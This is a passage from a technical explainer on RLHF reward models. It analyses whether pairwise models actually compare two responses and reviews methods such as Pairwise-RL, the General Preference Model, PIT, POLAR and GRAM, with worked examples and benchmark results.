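If the responses are identical, both probabilities come from the same input. They add up to 1, so the reward is exactly 0.5. This is true of any network, even an untrained one, and so it is no evidence that the model compares the responses. Suppose the model ignores the second response and p(yes | y1, y2) is σ(f(y1)). The reward is then

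R(y1, y2) = ½ + ½[σ(f(y1)) − σ(f(y2))].

Each run of the model ignores one response, but the average depends on both.

#### Accuracy and policy results

The researchers compared their model with a pointwise one. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each ranked correctly, on data like the training set and on data with unfamiliar prompts:

| Test data | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, other order | Pairwise, both orders | Pointwise |
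|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 68.3 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 65.8 |
| Out of distribution | 74.4 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 70.9 |

On RewardBench, the pairwise model scored 91.0% with both orders, which the researchers call comparable to the pointwise result.

In distribution, about a third of the pairwise model's 3.7-point lead came from running it twice. Out of distribution, its accuracy differed by almost four points between the two orders, despite the swapped training pairs and the penalty. In the weaker order, it was slightly less accurate than the pointwise model. The models also differed in format, since only the pairwise model answered in words. The researchers did not test the parts separately, so the results support the combination but not any single remedy.

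A 70-billion-parameter policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 50.9 overall on ByteDance's internal tests. Another trained with a pairwise version of PPO scored 52.3. The pairwise version also did better on six of eight public benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (55.1 against 52.1), and IFEval, which tests instruction following (86.7 against 84.3). It did worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (45.9 against 47.4), and slightly worse on the reasoning test BBH.

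One result is weak evidence that the reward model actually compares the two responses. The researchers trained a pointwise model to reproduce the pairwise rewards as differences between separate scores, then used it to train the value model, the part of PPO that predicts the reward a partly written response will earn. Policies trained this way did worse on five of six skills than policies whose value model read the reference response. On reasoning, for example, they scored 36.8 against 39.5.

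The researchers argue that separate scores cannot capture what a model learns from seeing both responses at once. But in their published formula, the difference between two scores has to match the pairwise reward. For identical responses, that difference is zero and the reward is 0.5, so the pointwise model would make errors even if the pairwise rewards contained no interaction between the responses.

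### Scores that reverse by construction

A developer can also subtract the raw scores from the two orders. For any pairwise model f, define the symmetrised score

F(y1, y2) = f(y1, y2) − f(y2, y1).

A model can score two responses with the difference F(y, y′) = f(y, y′) − f(y′, y). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of F, and F(y, y) = 0 without any training. Any score r that already reverses sign can be written this way with f = ½r. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* proves that the ideal predictor reverses sign whenever the loss treats the two orders alike, and it builds a network of this form. On MQ2008, a public dataset of search results, the network's test accuracy was about 84%. A rival design that passed the same difference through a steep step function did worse and trained less stably as the step became steeper.

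A symmetrised model has an antisymmetric score, so it must use both responses to rank anything. If the score depended on y1 alone, so that F(y1, y2) = h(y1), antisymmetry would require h(y1) = −h(y2) for every pair of responses. Setting y2 equal to y1 gives h(y1) = −h(y1), so h is zero everywhere.

The network f inside it can still ignore one of them. If f(y1, y2) = g(y1), then

F(y1, y2) = g(y1) − g(y2),

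which is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The result is the same if f uses only the second response and returns −g(y2), or if f is a copy detector. Here are the scores for the two egg answers when g gives them 1.5 and 0.5, with the Pairwise-RL average for comparison:

| Comparison | f alone | Symmetrised score | Pairwise-RL average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better against worse | 1.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Worse against better | 0.5 | −1 | 0.40 |
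| Better against itself | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Worse against itself | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both ways of combining the orders correct the positive score that f alone gives the worse answer.

Symmetrising does not make f more likely to compare the responses, because applying the Bradley-Terry loss to F gives −log σ(f(w, l) − f(l, w)), which is the difference loss that allows the shortcut. Symmetrising could still have made the early model that Wang and colleagues abandoned useful. That model ignored y2, so scoring each pair in both orders and subtracting one score from the other would have turned it into a Bradley-Terry model without retraining.

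Symmetrising the model therefore makes the collapse less harmful but harder to detect. Whatever f has learned, the score is zero for identical responses and changes sign when the responses are swapped. Replacing y2 with a better response still lowers the score, as it should. But the model may not compare the two texts directly, even though each of its two inputs contains both responses and so takes the compute that a direct comparison would need.

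One can test for an interaction in the score with three responses. In an additive model, F(a, b) + F(b, c) + F(c, a) is always zero. In the earlier example, the log-odds are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 5 for a over c, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 5 = −3 and the score contains an interaction.

### Earlier ranking networks

Researchers who rank search results built this symmetry into networks before pairwise reward models became common. DirectRanker, from *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (2019), runs two documents through identical networks, subtracts their features and passes the difference to one output neuron. The neuron has an antisymmetric activation function and no bias, the constant normally added to a neuron's input. The output for two identical documents is therefore exactly zero, whereas a bias of 0.3 would make a document appear to beat itself. *Ranking Creative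 Language Characteristics in Small Data Scenarios* (2020) credits 2008 work by Rigutini and colleagues for the guarantee that such a network produces a consistent ranking.

DirectRanker cannot ignore one document while using the other, because the same network processes both. It also cannot represent an interaction between them. *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) points out that it effectively learns one utility score per item and compares the scores. CmpNN, an earlier network, also outputs zero for identical items and reverses its output when the items are swapped, but it can represent cyclic preferences. If its interaction weights are zero, it reduces to DirectRanker. Like a symmetrised reward model, CmpNN can represent a real comparison but is not guaranteed to learn one.

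### The General Preference Model

The relational model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, called the General Preference Model (GPM), reads each response separately, together with the prompt, and turns it into a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding) instead of a single score. In the simplest case the vector has two numbers, (a, b), and the score for y1 over y2 is

s(y1, y2) = a1b2 − b1a2.

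Swapping the responses reverses the sign, and a response scores ab − ba = 0 against itself. The fixed matrix behind this formula, which the paper calls a skew-symmetric operator, rotates the first vector by 90 degrees before the model takes its dot product with the second. Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of numbers, and the model adds up the pairs' scores with weights that depend on the prompt.

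Take three responses with the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87):

| Comparison | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) | 0.87 |
| B over C | (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) | 0.87 |
| C over A | (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 | 0.87 |

The vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, and each response beats the next one anticlockwise. The researchers divided scores by 0.1 before applying the logistic function, so a score of 0.87 corresponds to a preference probability above 99.9%.

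The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the second number, b, is the same for every response. If b is always 1, the score is a1 − a2. The two egg answers would then have the vectors (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the score would be 1.

The GPM cannot ignore just one response, because the same network produces both vectors and the formula multiplies them together. However, neither response can attend to the other, so the GPM cannot check one egg answer against the text of the other. It can compare only the information in their two vectors. Like a pointwise model, it needs only one run of the language model per response.

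#### Measured gains

The table gives the average accuracy of the GPM and a Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench. It also includes later results from Huang and colleagues on RewardBench 2, where the model has to find the best of four responses. For the GPM and the hybrid model, it shows the best vector length tested:

| Benchmark and language model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | Hybrid of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
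| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-it | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B-it | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The GPM's gain of 7.4 points with the smaller model shrank to 0.5 on the newer benchmark, and its gain with the larger model disappeared. Huang and colleagues tried only vectors of two and four numbers, but the best results on RewardBench came from vectors of six and eight. Even so, the GPM's advantage seems to depend heavily on the benchmark.

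On artificial cycles, the GPM reached 100% accuracy and the Bradley-Terry model between 50.0% and 62.9%. No single ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The researchers made these cycles by switching criteria, so that one response might beat another on honesty but lose to a third on helpfulness. The test therefore shows that the GPM can represent cycles, but not how often people's overall preferences form them.

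The researchers also used both kinds of model to train policies, which they evaluated on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers. After three rounds, policies trained with the GPM had higher raw win rates in all four settings, but lower win rates in all four after a correction for length. In one setting, their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for policies trained with the Bradley-Terry model. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from longer answers.

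#### Work that builds on it

Huang and colleagues found a weakness in how the GPM combines cycles with overall quality. Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than A, B and C. With two-number vectors, D beats only the responses in the half circle ahead of it, so it cannot beat all three if they are evenly spaced around the circle. Longer vectors can solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, there is a cycle for which the model cannot represent a response that beats every member.

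Their hybrid model adds an ordinary difference of scores, g(y1) − g(y2), to the GPM's score, so a response with a high enough g is always preferred to the others. They tested it on artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle among three others. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, and then to 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid reached 75% sooner.

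With preference models based on Gemma-2B-it, a policy trained with the hybrid won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 42.1% for the GPM and 40.9% for the Bradley-Terry model. Some of the gain may be due to the hybrid policy's new training schedule, which used only the ranking part in the first round and added the cyclic part gradually.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses the GPM as the reward for online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps writing new responses as it trains. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. For each pair of numbers in the vectors, the method averages a response's scores against the other seven and rescales the averages to a common spread. It then adds up each response's rescaled averages across the pairs of numbers. The researchers treat a pair that starts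 to dominate as a sign that the policy is exploiting the reward, so a controller reduces that pair's weight.

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.92% for GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. Its answers were also shorter, at 1,600 tokens compared with 1,893.

Cycles probably explain little of this gain. In the example with A, B and C, each response beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so all three averages are zero and the policy isn't trained to favor any of them. Ablations suggest that the benefit comes from scoring several aspects of quality separately. The win rate was 44.21% with one pair of numbers per vector and 56.51% with three pairs. Rescaling all the pairs together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points, and switching off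 the controller lowered it by 3.67. Umer and colleagues used a single preference dataset and caution that the best number of pairs may differ for others.

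## What an ignored reference response does to policy training

A reward model that ignores its second response, the reference, can still train a good policy. Training compares outputs that share a prompt and reference, so anything the reference adds to the score by itself is the same for all of them.

### Why the reference often cancels

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π0. Fix the prompt and the reference, and write r(y) for the score of output y. The objective is

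Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π0(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Now define the policy

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

Adding a quantity c that depends only on the prompt and the reference to the reward r(y) multiplies both Z and every output's exp(r(y)/β) by exp(c/β), so π* stays the same. The scores g(y) and g(y) − g(reference) therefore have the same optimal policy. Suppose the two egg answers are equally likely at the start, β is 1, and g gives them 1.5 and 0.5. The optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. If the reference scores 0.5, subtracting it leaves 1 and 0, and the figure is still 73%.

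The scale of the score still affects the trained policy. For the family r(y1, y2) = αf(y1) − (1 − α)f(y2), the optimal policy is proportional to π0(y) exp(αf(y)/β). A model that uses only the first response (α = 1) therefore gives the same optimal policy as a balanced model (α = ½) with β halved. The difference loss is the same for both models, but they lead to different policies unless the developer retunes β or the algorithm rescales the rewards.

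The cancellation does not extend to a copy detector, which scores an unchanged copy of the reference 0 and any other output f. Suppose the reference is a bad draft with f = −2, and the policy finds a modest improvement with f = −1. The improvement scores −1 and a copy scores 0, so training favours leaving the draft alone. If the draft is good, with f = 2, a copy still scores 0 but a slightly worse rewrite with f = 1 scores 1, so training favours the worse rewrite.

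### Rewards that are probabilities

Some methods reward an output with its estimated probability of beating the reference, which puts the score through the logistic function. Suppose two outputs have g values of 4 and 6, and the reference has 5. Their rewards are σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73. If the model ignores the reference, the rewards are σ(4) = 0.982 and σ(6) = 0.998. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy produces the better output 99% of the time if the model uses the reference and 54% if it ignores it. A reference of similar quality keeps the rewards on the steep part of the logistic curve, where differences between good answers still change the reward substantially.

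Averaging over both orders, as in Pairwise-RL, does not solve this. If the model ignores its second response, the reference adds the same amount to every output's average, so the policy learns only from ½σ(f(y)).

Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives an exact condition for when the opponent makes no difference to such rewards. Let P(y, y′) be the probability that people prefer y to y′, and let a response's reward be its average chance of beating an opponent drawn from some distribution. Changing that distribution leaves all the differences between rewards unchanged exactly when

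P(y, y′) = ½ + c(y) − c(y′)

for some score c. Vojnović calls these preferences degenerate. One direction is easy to see, because averaging over opponents gives ½ + c(y) minus the opponents' average c, and every response shares that last term.

Bradley-Terry preferences are generally not degenerate, because they add in log-odds rather than in probabilities. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and therefore 2 for a over c. Against b, a wins 73% of the time and c wins 27%, a gap of 46 points. Against a copy of a, a wins 50% and c wins 12%, a gap of 38 points. The choice of opponent therefore changes the rewards even when preferences fit on a single scale.

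With only two possible responses, preferences are always degenerate. If a beats b 73% of the time, a's win rate is 23 points higher than b's whether the opponent is a (50% vs. 27%) or b (73% vs. 50%). An experiment in which the policy chooses between two responses would therefore not show this effect.

### Opponents that change during training

Against a fixed opponent, each response has a fixed chance of winning, which a pointwise model could in principle learn. Vojnović points out that degeneracy matters only when the opponent changes. The opponent changes in Nash learning from human feedback, a 2023 method by Munos and colleagues that compares a policy with its own current outputs.

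Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. A is the best response against a fixed opponent B. A policy trained against its own outputs cannot settle on A, because C would then win 90% of the time. If the three responses are equally likely at the start, the stable policy gives each a third of the time, and every response wins half its comparisons. A reward model that ignores the opponent gives each response one fixed score. Unless the three scores are equal, a policy with a weak KL penalty settles almost entirely on one response, which another response beats 90% of the time.

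Vojnović also bounds how far the KL penalty can move the stable policy from this ideal. No rival policy can beat the stable policy in more than ½ + β log(1/m) of comparisons, where m is the starting probability of the least likely response. For three equally likely responses and β = 0.05, the limit is 55.5%. The bound is too loose to be much use for a language model, because most possible responses have a tiny starting probability.

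Cycles may be too rare for this to matter much in practice. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) trained a pairwise model and tested it on 1,000 triples of summaries, each with one summary from each of three policies. Only 1.4% of the triples formed a cycle. But weaker interactions were common. The sum F(a, b) + F(b, c) + F(c, a), which is zero for any additive score, had a median size of 0.96. On average, the log-odds for each pair were 0.384 away from the nearest Bradley-Terry fit, or about three percentage points in preference probability. These figures come from a trained model, so some of the interaction may be model error.

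Preferences can also depend on the reference without forming a cycle. For example, when a user wants a revised email to keep the draft's tone, the best revision depends on the draft. If the reward model ignores the draft, the optimal policy is proportional to π0(y | draft) exp(f(y)/β), so the draft affects the result only through the starting policy π0. As the developer lowers the penalty weight β, the policy moves towards the email with the highest score f(y), regardless of the draft.

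### Scores used as thresholds or weights

A system that revises its own answers can accept a revision whenever r(revision, draft) is positive, but this rule fails if the reward model ignores the draft. The model gives "Boil it until it is done" a score of 0.5 whatever the draft says, so the system would accept it as a replacement for the answer that gives a time. If all the answers to an easy prompt score above zero, the system accepts every revision, and the rule never ends the process. If all the answers to a hard prompt score below zero, the system rejects every improvement.

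The shared offset that the PIT loss allows causes the same kind of error. Subtracting the draft's self-score fixes both problems, because the offset cancels in r(y, draft) − r(draft, draft), and this difference equals f(y) − f(draft) for a model that ignores the draft. This doesn't help with a copy detector, whose self-scores are already zero. Subtracting the reverse-order score, r(draft, y), works in all three cases.

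Ignoring a response distorts weights in a different way. The reward difference model weights each preference pair by its estimated gap, so it compares gaps across pairs with different second responses. Suppose f gives the responses in one pair 4.0 and 3.9, and those in another 1 and −3. The true gaps are 0.1 and 4, but a model that ignores the worse response returns 4 and 1, which gives the near-tie four times the weight of the clear win.

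### Training the PIT policy

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned PIT's policy to write the better response in each preference pair after reading the worse one. They then ran two rounds of reinforcement learning, with r(x, y, reference) as the reward. The first round used the responses in the dataset as references, and the second used responses from a policy they had trained with ordinary RLHF.

The second round was harder because the references were better. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred the ordinary policy's responses to the better responses in the dataset in 71.85% of cases and the reverse in 17.19%. The table shows how much PIT improved on the ordinary policy's responses, measured as its win rate minus its loss rate in percentage points. The judges were GPT-4, on 128 examples per dataset, and DeBERTa, a small pointwise reward model trained by another group, on 1,000:

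| Dataset | GPT-4 | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 28.13 | 14.00 |
| Summaries | 20.31 | 7.2 |
| Synthetic instructions | 33.59 | – |

The win and loss rates imply a standard error of about 8 points for GPT-4's HH-RLHF figure and 3 for DeBERTa's, so both evaluations show a clear improvement. The researchers also used this data to compare PIT with Self-Refine, which prompts a language model to criticise and rewrite its own answer. PIT trailed Self-Refine by 3.91 points in the GPT-4 evaluation, but led by 3.70 points in the DeBERTa evaluation and 23.53 points in the human evaluation.

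Both rounds of reinforcement learning were necessary. DeBERTa's margin on HH-RLHF was 14.00 points with both rounds, 4.40 with only the first, and 0.20 with only the second, and neither of the last two figures is clearly different from zero. During training with only the second round, the policy's rewards had difficulty rising above the level that indicates responses about as good as the references.

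These results show that the choice of references matters, but not that the reward model has to use them. The policy reads the reference too, so changing the references changes its task. A policy trained only on improving mediocre answers may fail on good ones, even with a perfect reward. One that starts with good answers may rarely find an improvement to learn from. Both problems could occur even if the reward model scored only the new response.

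Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with their early reward model that ignored the reference. They also did not report training the revision policy with their pointwise model, which had been trained on the same preference data. Under the cancellation argument, a policy trained with the pointwise model could do about as well as PIT if people's preferences are close to Bradley-Terry and the pointwise model is as accurate as PIT's reward model, as it was on HH-RLHF.

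The researchers tested repeated revision by applying PIT five times to each of 1,000 HH-RLHF responses. They used DeBERTa to compare all the versions, along with five rounds of Self-Refine. The original responses had an Elo score of 921 and PIT's first revisions had 1033, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 66% for the revisions over the originals. The next four rounds scored 1016, 1018, 1036 and 1025, so further revision brought no steady gain. The researchers suggest stopping when a revision is identical to the previous version, which sometimes happened when they reduced the randomness of the output. They did not test the reward model's own score as a stopping rule.

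### POLAR

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, treat the reference as an example to match. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to judge whether two responses come from the same language model, then fine-tunes it on human rankings.

For each piece of pre-training text, they drew two language models at random from a large pool. One wrote two continuations, a1 and a2, and the other wrote b. With a1 as the reference, the loss is

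−log σ(r(a2, a1) − r(b, a1)).

A reward model that ignores the reference can reduce this loss only by scoring a2 above b. But the two language models are equally likely to have their roles swapped, and then the other model's text should score higher. On new text, the average loss of such a reward model cannot fall below 0.69, the loss from guessing. An additive model does no better, because the reference's contribution cancels when the two scores are subtracted. POLAR's pre-training therefore requires an interaction between the two responses, while the difference loss and the PIT loss do not.

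The fine-tuning loss removes this requirement. Annotators rank three responses to a prompt, a above b above c, and the best one is always the reference:

−log σ(r(b, a) − r(c, a)).

Since b always beats c, a pointwise scorer with f(b) > f(c) fits every example. The reference may still help the model recognise a good answer, but the loss no longer requires the model to use it. Fine-tuning takes one pass through about 150,000 examples, so the model may well keep what it learned in pre-training.

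#### What the reference adds

Dou and colleagues also trained policies with reward models that skipped the pre-training, some with a reference and some without. The table gives the policies' average score on 20 benchmarks, for reward models of two sizes. The policies started from InternLM3-8B-Instruct, which scored 56.49 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
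|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without a reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Fine-tuned with a reference | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned with a reference | 62.60 | 63.18 |

The reference added 1.85 points with the smaller reward model and 1.03 with the larger one. If the models in the second row had ignored the reference, they should have done about as well as those in the first. The gains therefore suggest that a model can learn to use the reference even when its loss does not require it to. The researchers averaged over several runs but do not report the spread, so the smaller gain in particular is uncertain.

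With the larger reward model, the reference raised coding scores by 2.25 points and knowledge scores by 2.00, but hardly changed scores on general tasks or instruction following. This would make sense if the reference works as an answer key. Strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the references for policy training, so a reward model could check an output against a probable solution, while a pointwise model would have to work out the solution itself. The cancellation argument does not cover this benefit, because it assumes that the model can already compute g(y).

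The policy also could not benefit fully from the references without the reward model. When Dou and colleagues trained the same policy to imitate the references directly, it scored 56.44, almost exactly its starting score. It scored 63.18 when trained with the full 7-billion-parameter POLAR model.

Adding a reference to the prompts of two ordinary reward models made them less accurate at choosing the response that people preferred. Skywork-Reward-27B's average accuracy fell from 72.4% to 70.6%, and InternLM2-Reward-20B's fell from 66.7% to 64.5%. Neither model had been trained to use a reference.

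#### Copies and borrowed references

POLAR's scores strongly favour copies of the reference. In one example, the prompt asks for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. An exact copy of the reference scored 0.467, while a different summary that the researchers also considered concise and witty scored −6.918. A near-copy with factual errors scored −7.711, so the model does not reward similar wording alone. The score difference between the two good summaries does not cancel, and with β = 1 it would multiply the odds of the copy relative to the other summary by about 1,600. The policy may therefore learn to imitate the reference when another answer would be equally good.

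Dou and colleagues also report preliminary signs that a reference from another prompt can work if the two prompts require similar reasoning. They see this as a way to reduce annotation costs. But a model that ignored the reference would also keep preferring correct answers after such a switch, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses the reference. A change in scores when a correct reference is replaced with an incorrect one would be better evidence that it does.

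### GRAM

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) use a pairwise model that reads two responses and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one. They first train it to write pairs of responses without any preference labels, then fine-tune it on labelled pairs. To score a single response, they compare it with a generated reference in both orders and average the response's two probabilities of winning. During PPO, the policy generates the reference by greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at each step. The reference can therefore improve along with the policy, which helps keep the comparison close.

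GRAM's average has the same form as the one in Pairwise-RL, so the reference drops out of policy training if the model ignores its second response. The rewards could then level off as the policy improves. Label smoothing reduces this risk. In fine-tuning, GRAM sets the target probability for the correct label to 0.9 instead of 1, so the loss is lowest at log-odds of 2.2, where the logistic curve still has a noticeable slope. But a model that ignores its second response can still meet the smoothed targets in both orders, with f(w) = 2.2 and f(l) = −2.2.

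The researchers trained policies with several reward models and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The starting policy won 3.08% of comparisons. Training raised this to 11.12% with GRAM, 5.80% with an ordinary generative pairwise model and 4.13% with a regularised pointwise model. GRAM and the ordinary generative model both score against a reference, so the gap between them reflects GRAM's extra pre-training and label smoothing. The smaller gap between the ordinary generative model and the pointwise one could come from the reference, but those two also differ in output format and training loss.

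Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that rewarding an output for how much better it is than the reference works better than rewarding its quality directly. They cite 2024 work by Li and colleagues, which found that such rewards make training more stable. This is compatible with the cancellation argument, which concerns only the policy that training would eventually reach. Subtracting the reference's score leaves the average update unchanged, but it can reduce noise by removing differences between easy and hard prompts. A pointwise model can provide the same benefit if the developer scores the reference separately and subtracts that score. Wang, Gan and colleagues did not report comparing GRAM with a pointwise model used this way, a test that would show whether reading the two responses together adds anything.

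## Reward models that ignore the prompt, the image or the action

Reward models, both pointwise and pairwise, can also ignore the prompt. Suppose the prompt changes to "How long do I boil an egg for a hard yolk?" Six minutes is now too short, so "Boil it until it is done" becomes the better of the two egg answers. A model that scores only the response text still ranks the two answers as it did before.

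### Why the loss can fall without the prompt

A pointwise score can be split into three parts,

s(x, y) = g(x) + f(y) + k(x, y),

where g depends only on the prompt, f only on the response, and k on how well the two fit together. Both responses in a preference pair share the prompt, so g(x) cancels and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

−log σ(f(w) − f(l) + k(x, w) − k(x, l)).

Because responses rarely appear in more than one pair, f alone can bring this loss close to zero. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the loss can fall even if the model ignores the prompt.

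A reward model can use the prompt x only by learning k, the interaction between prompt and response, because a term g(x) that depends on the prompt alone adds the same amount to both responses' scores and never changes their ranking. A pairwise model, by contrast, can use the second response without learning any interaction.

Mao and colleagues tested a published reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two datasets from its own training data. They replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and recomputed the reward gaps, which stayed centred around their original values. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, ran a similar test on six reward models that they had trained on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. The table gives the accuracy of four of them, in per cent:

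| Language model | Original prompt | Placeholder text as prompt | Random prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Base | 63.86 | 64.13 | 64.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.04 | 62.23 | 60.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 56.25 | 60.05 | 61.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.88 | 58.15 | 56.25 |

Across all six models, changing the prompt left the preferred response the same in about 85 to 92% of cases. But these reward models were weak. People had preferred the longer response in 59.78% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer one would have matched or beaten some of the models. So a model can reach this accuracy without the prompt, but a stronger model might depend on it more.

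A reward gap that persists when the prompt changes is also not always an error. Clear writing makes a response better under many prompts. Under a random prompt, both responses are usually off-topic, so neither ranking is clearly right. A prompt that should reverse the preference, like the one about the hard yolk, is a better test of whether the model ignores the prompt.

### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

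Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two responses, Δ(x), into a prompt-free part, Δ_free, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, Δ(x) − Δ_free. They place the boundary so that the prompt-related part favours neither response on average:

average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − Δ_free) = ½.

The researchers derived this condition from information theory by requiring that the preferences implied by the prompt-related part contain no information about the model's preferences averaged over prompts, but otherwise as much information as possible. The left side of the equation falls as Δ_free rises, so a binary search can find the solution without training a second model.

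Suppose the model scores one response 3 points above the other under one prompt and 1 point below it under a second prompt, and both prompts are equally likely. Then Δ_free is 1, because subtracting 1 from the gaps leaves prompt-related parts of 2 and −2, and σ(2) and σ(−2) average ½. An extreme gap affects Δ_free less than it would affect a plain average. For gaps of 0, 0 and 6, Δ_free is 1.08, while their mean is 2.

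The average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two responses. But hardly any prompt except the original would produce an answer about boiling an egg for six minutes, so with exact weights the original would dominate the average and Δ_free would be almost the whole gap. The method would then mainly select pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly. How well it isolates the prompt's effect therefore depends on how the weights are approximated.

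During training, the method computes Δ_free for each pair in a batch, updates the model on the pairs with small values, and puts the others back for a limited number of later attempts. A large positive Δ_free means that the model already favours the better response without the prompt, so further training on that pair would mostly strengthen this prompt-free preference. A negative value means that the model favours the worse response without the prompt. Selecting pairs can help because k can reduce the loss on pairs that f gets wrong.

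Mao and colleagues first tried this on a dataset in which the better response was longer in 80% of pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with their method. They then trained larger models on 300,000 pairs from a mix of public datasets. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 72% with ordinary training, 77% with RRM (the Google DeepMind method that adds responses from other prompts) and 82% with their method. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 66%, 70% and 75%.

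The gains are large, but RewardBench accuracy does not directly measure how much a model's reward gaps depend on the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that the true reward may not be a sum of these two parts, so they use the split only to select training pairs and do not use the prompt-related part as a reward.

### Attention to the context

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, looked for the same problem inside the network. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on HH-RLHF, where the context is the conversation up to the response, and gradually removed the context, oldest part first. Accuracy was 72.0% with the full context, 68.5% with 90% of its tokens removed, and 61.8% with 97% removed.

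The researchers also found that the information needed to judge a response tends to be near the end of the conversation, where the user's latest message is. Removing the oldest 90% often leaves much of this information in place, so the small drop at 90% is not strong evidence that the model ignores the context. The steeper fall between 90% and 97% suggests that the model did use the final part of the conversation.

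The attention measurements are also ambiguous. The markers at the start and end of the context took 60 to 89% of the attention, depending on the layer. The context as a whole received roughly as much as the response, or more. Little attention went to either, yet the model must have used the response to rank anything. More direct evidence comes from cases where the researchers edited the context to make a good response unsuitable and the response still received a fairly high reward.

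Their remedy, AttnRM, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. A language model first identifies the parts of the context that matter for judging the response. The reward model computes its score at the final token, and the first term rewards attention from that token to those parts. The second term penalises uneven attention, because the model could otherwise satisfy the first by attending strongly to a few uninformative tokens.

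Average accuracy on four sets of unfamiliar data rose from 58.80% to 60.74%, compared with 60.05% for WARM, an existing method that combines several reward models. The effect on policies was clearer for summarisation, where the context is the text to be summarised. There, the policy trained with AttnRM won 62% of comparisons with a policy trained with the standard reward model and lost 29%. On helpfulness, it won 38% and lost 22%. These results suggest that attention to the right passages helps. However, a network can attend to a passage without its content changing the score, so the extra terms do not guarantee that the model learns k.

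### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly measure how well a response fits its prompt. They assume that a response has two causes, the intention behind the prompt and features unrelated to it, such as length or flattery. A decoder should be able to recover the prompt from a response that addresses the intention. They trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, so that the unrelated features varied while the intention stayed the same. The decoder predicts an embedding of the prompt, and a lower squared error, e, means a closer fit.

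The reward model then trains with the loss

−log σ(s(x, w) − s(x, l) + κ[e(x, w) − e(x, l)]),

where κ sets the strength of the correction. If the better response also fits the prompt better, the term in brackets is negative, so the model must learn a larger gap. If the better response fits worse, a smaller gap is enough. The learned reward is in effect the ordinary one minus κe.

The decoder's error is a poor guide to quality. In a test on 300 preference pairs, the decoder gave the original response a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. It gave the original a lower error than the response people had rejected 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage because the error adds information that the preference labels lack. The labels are still needed to judge quality, since a response can be on topic and still be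 wrong.

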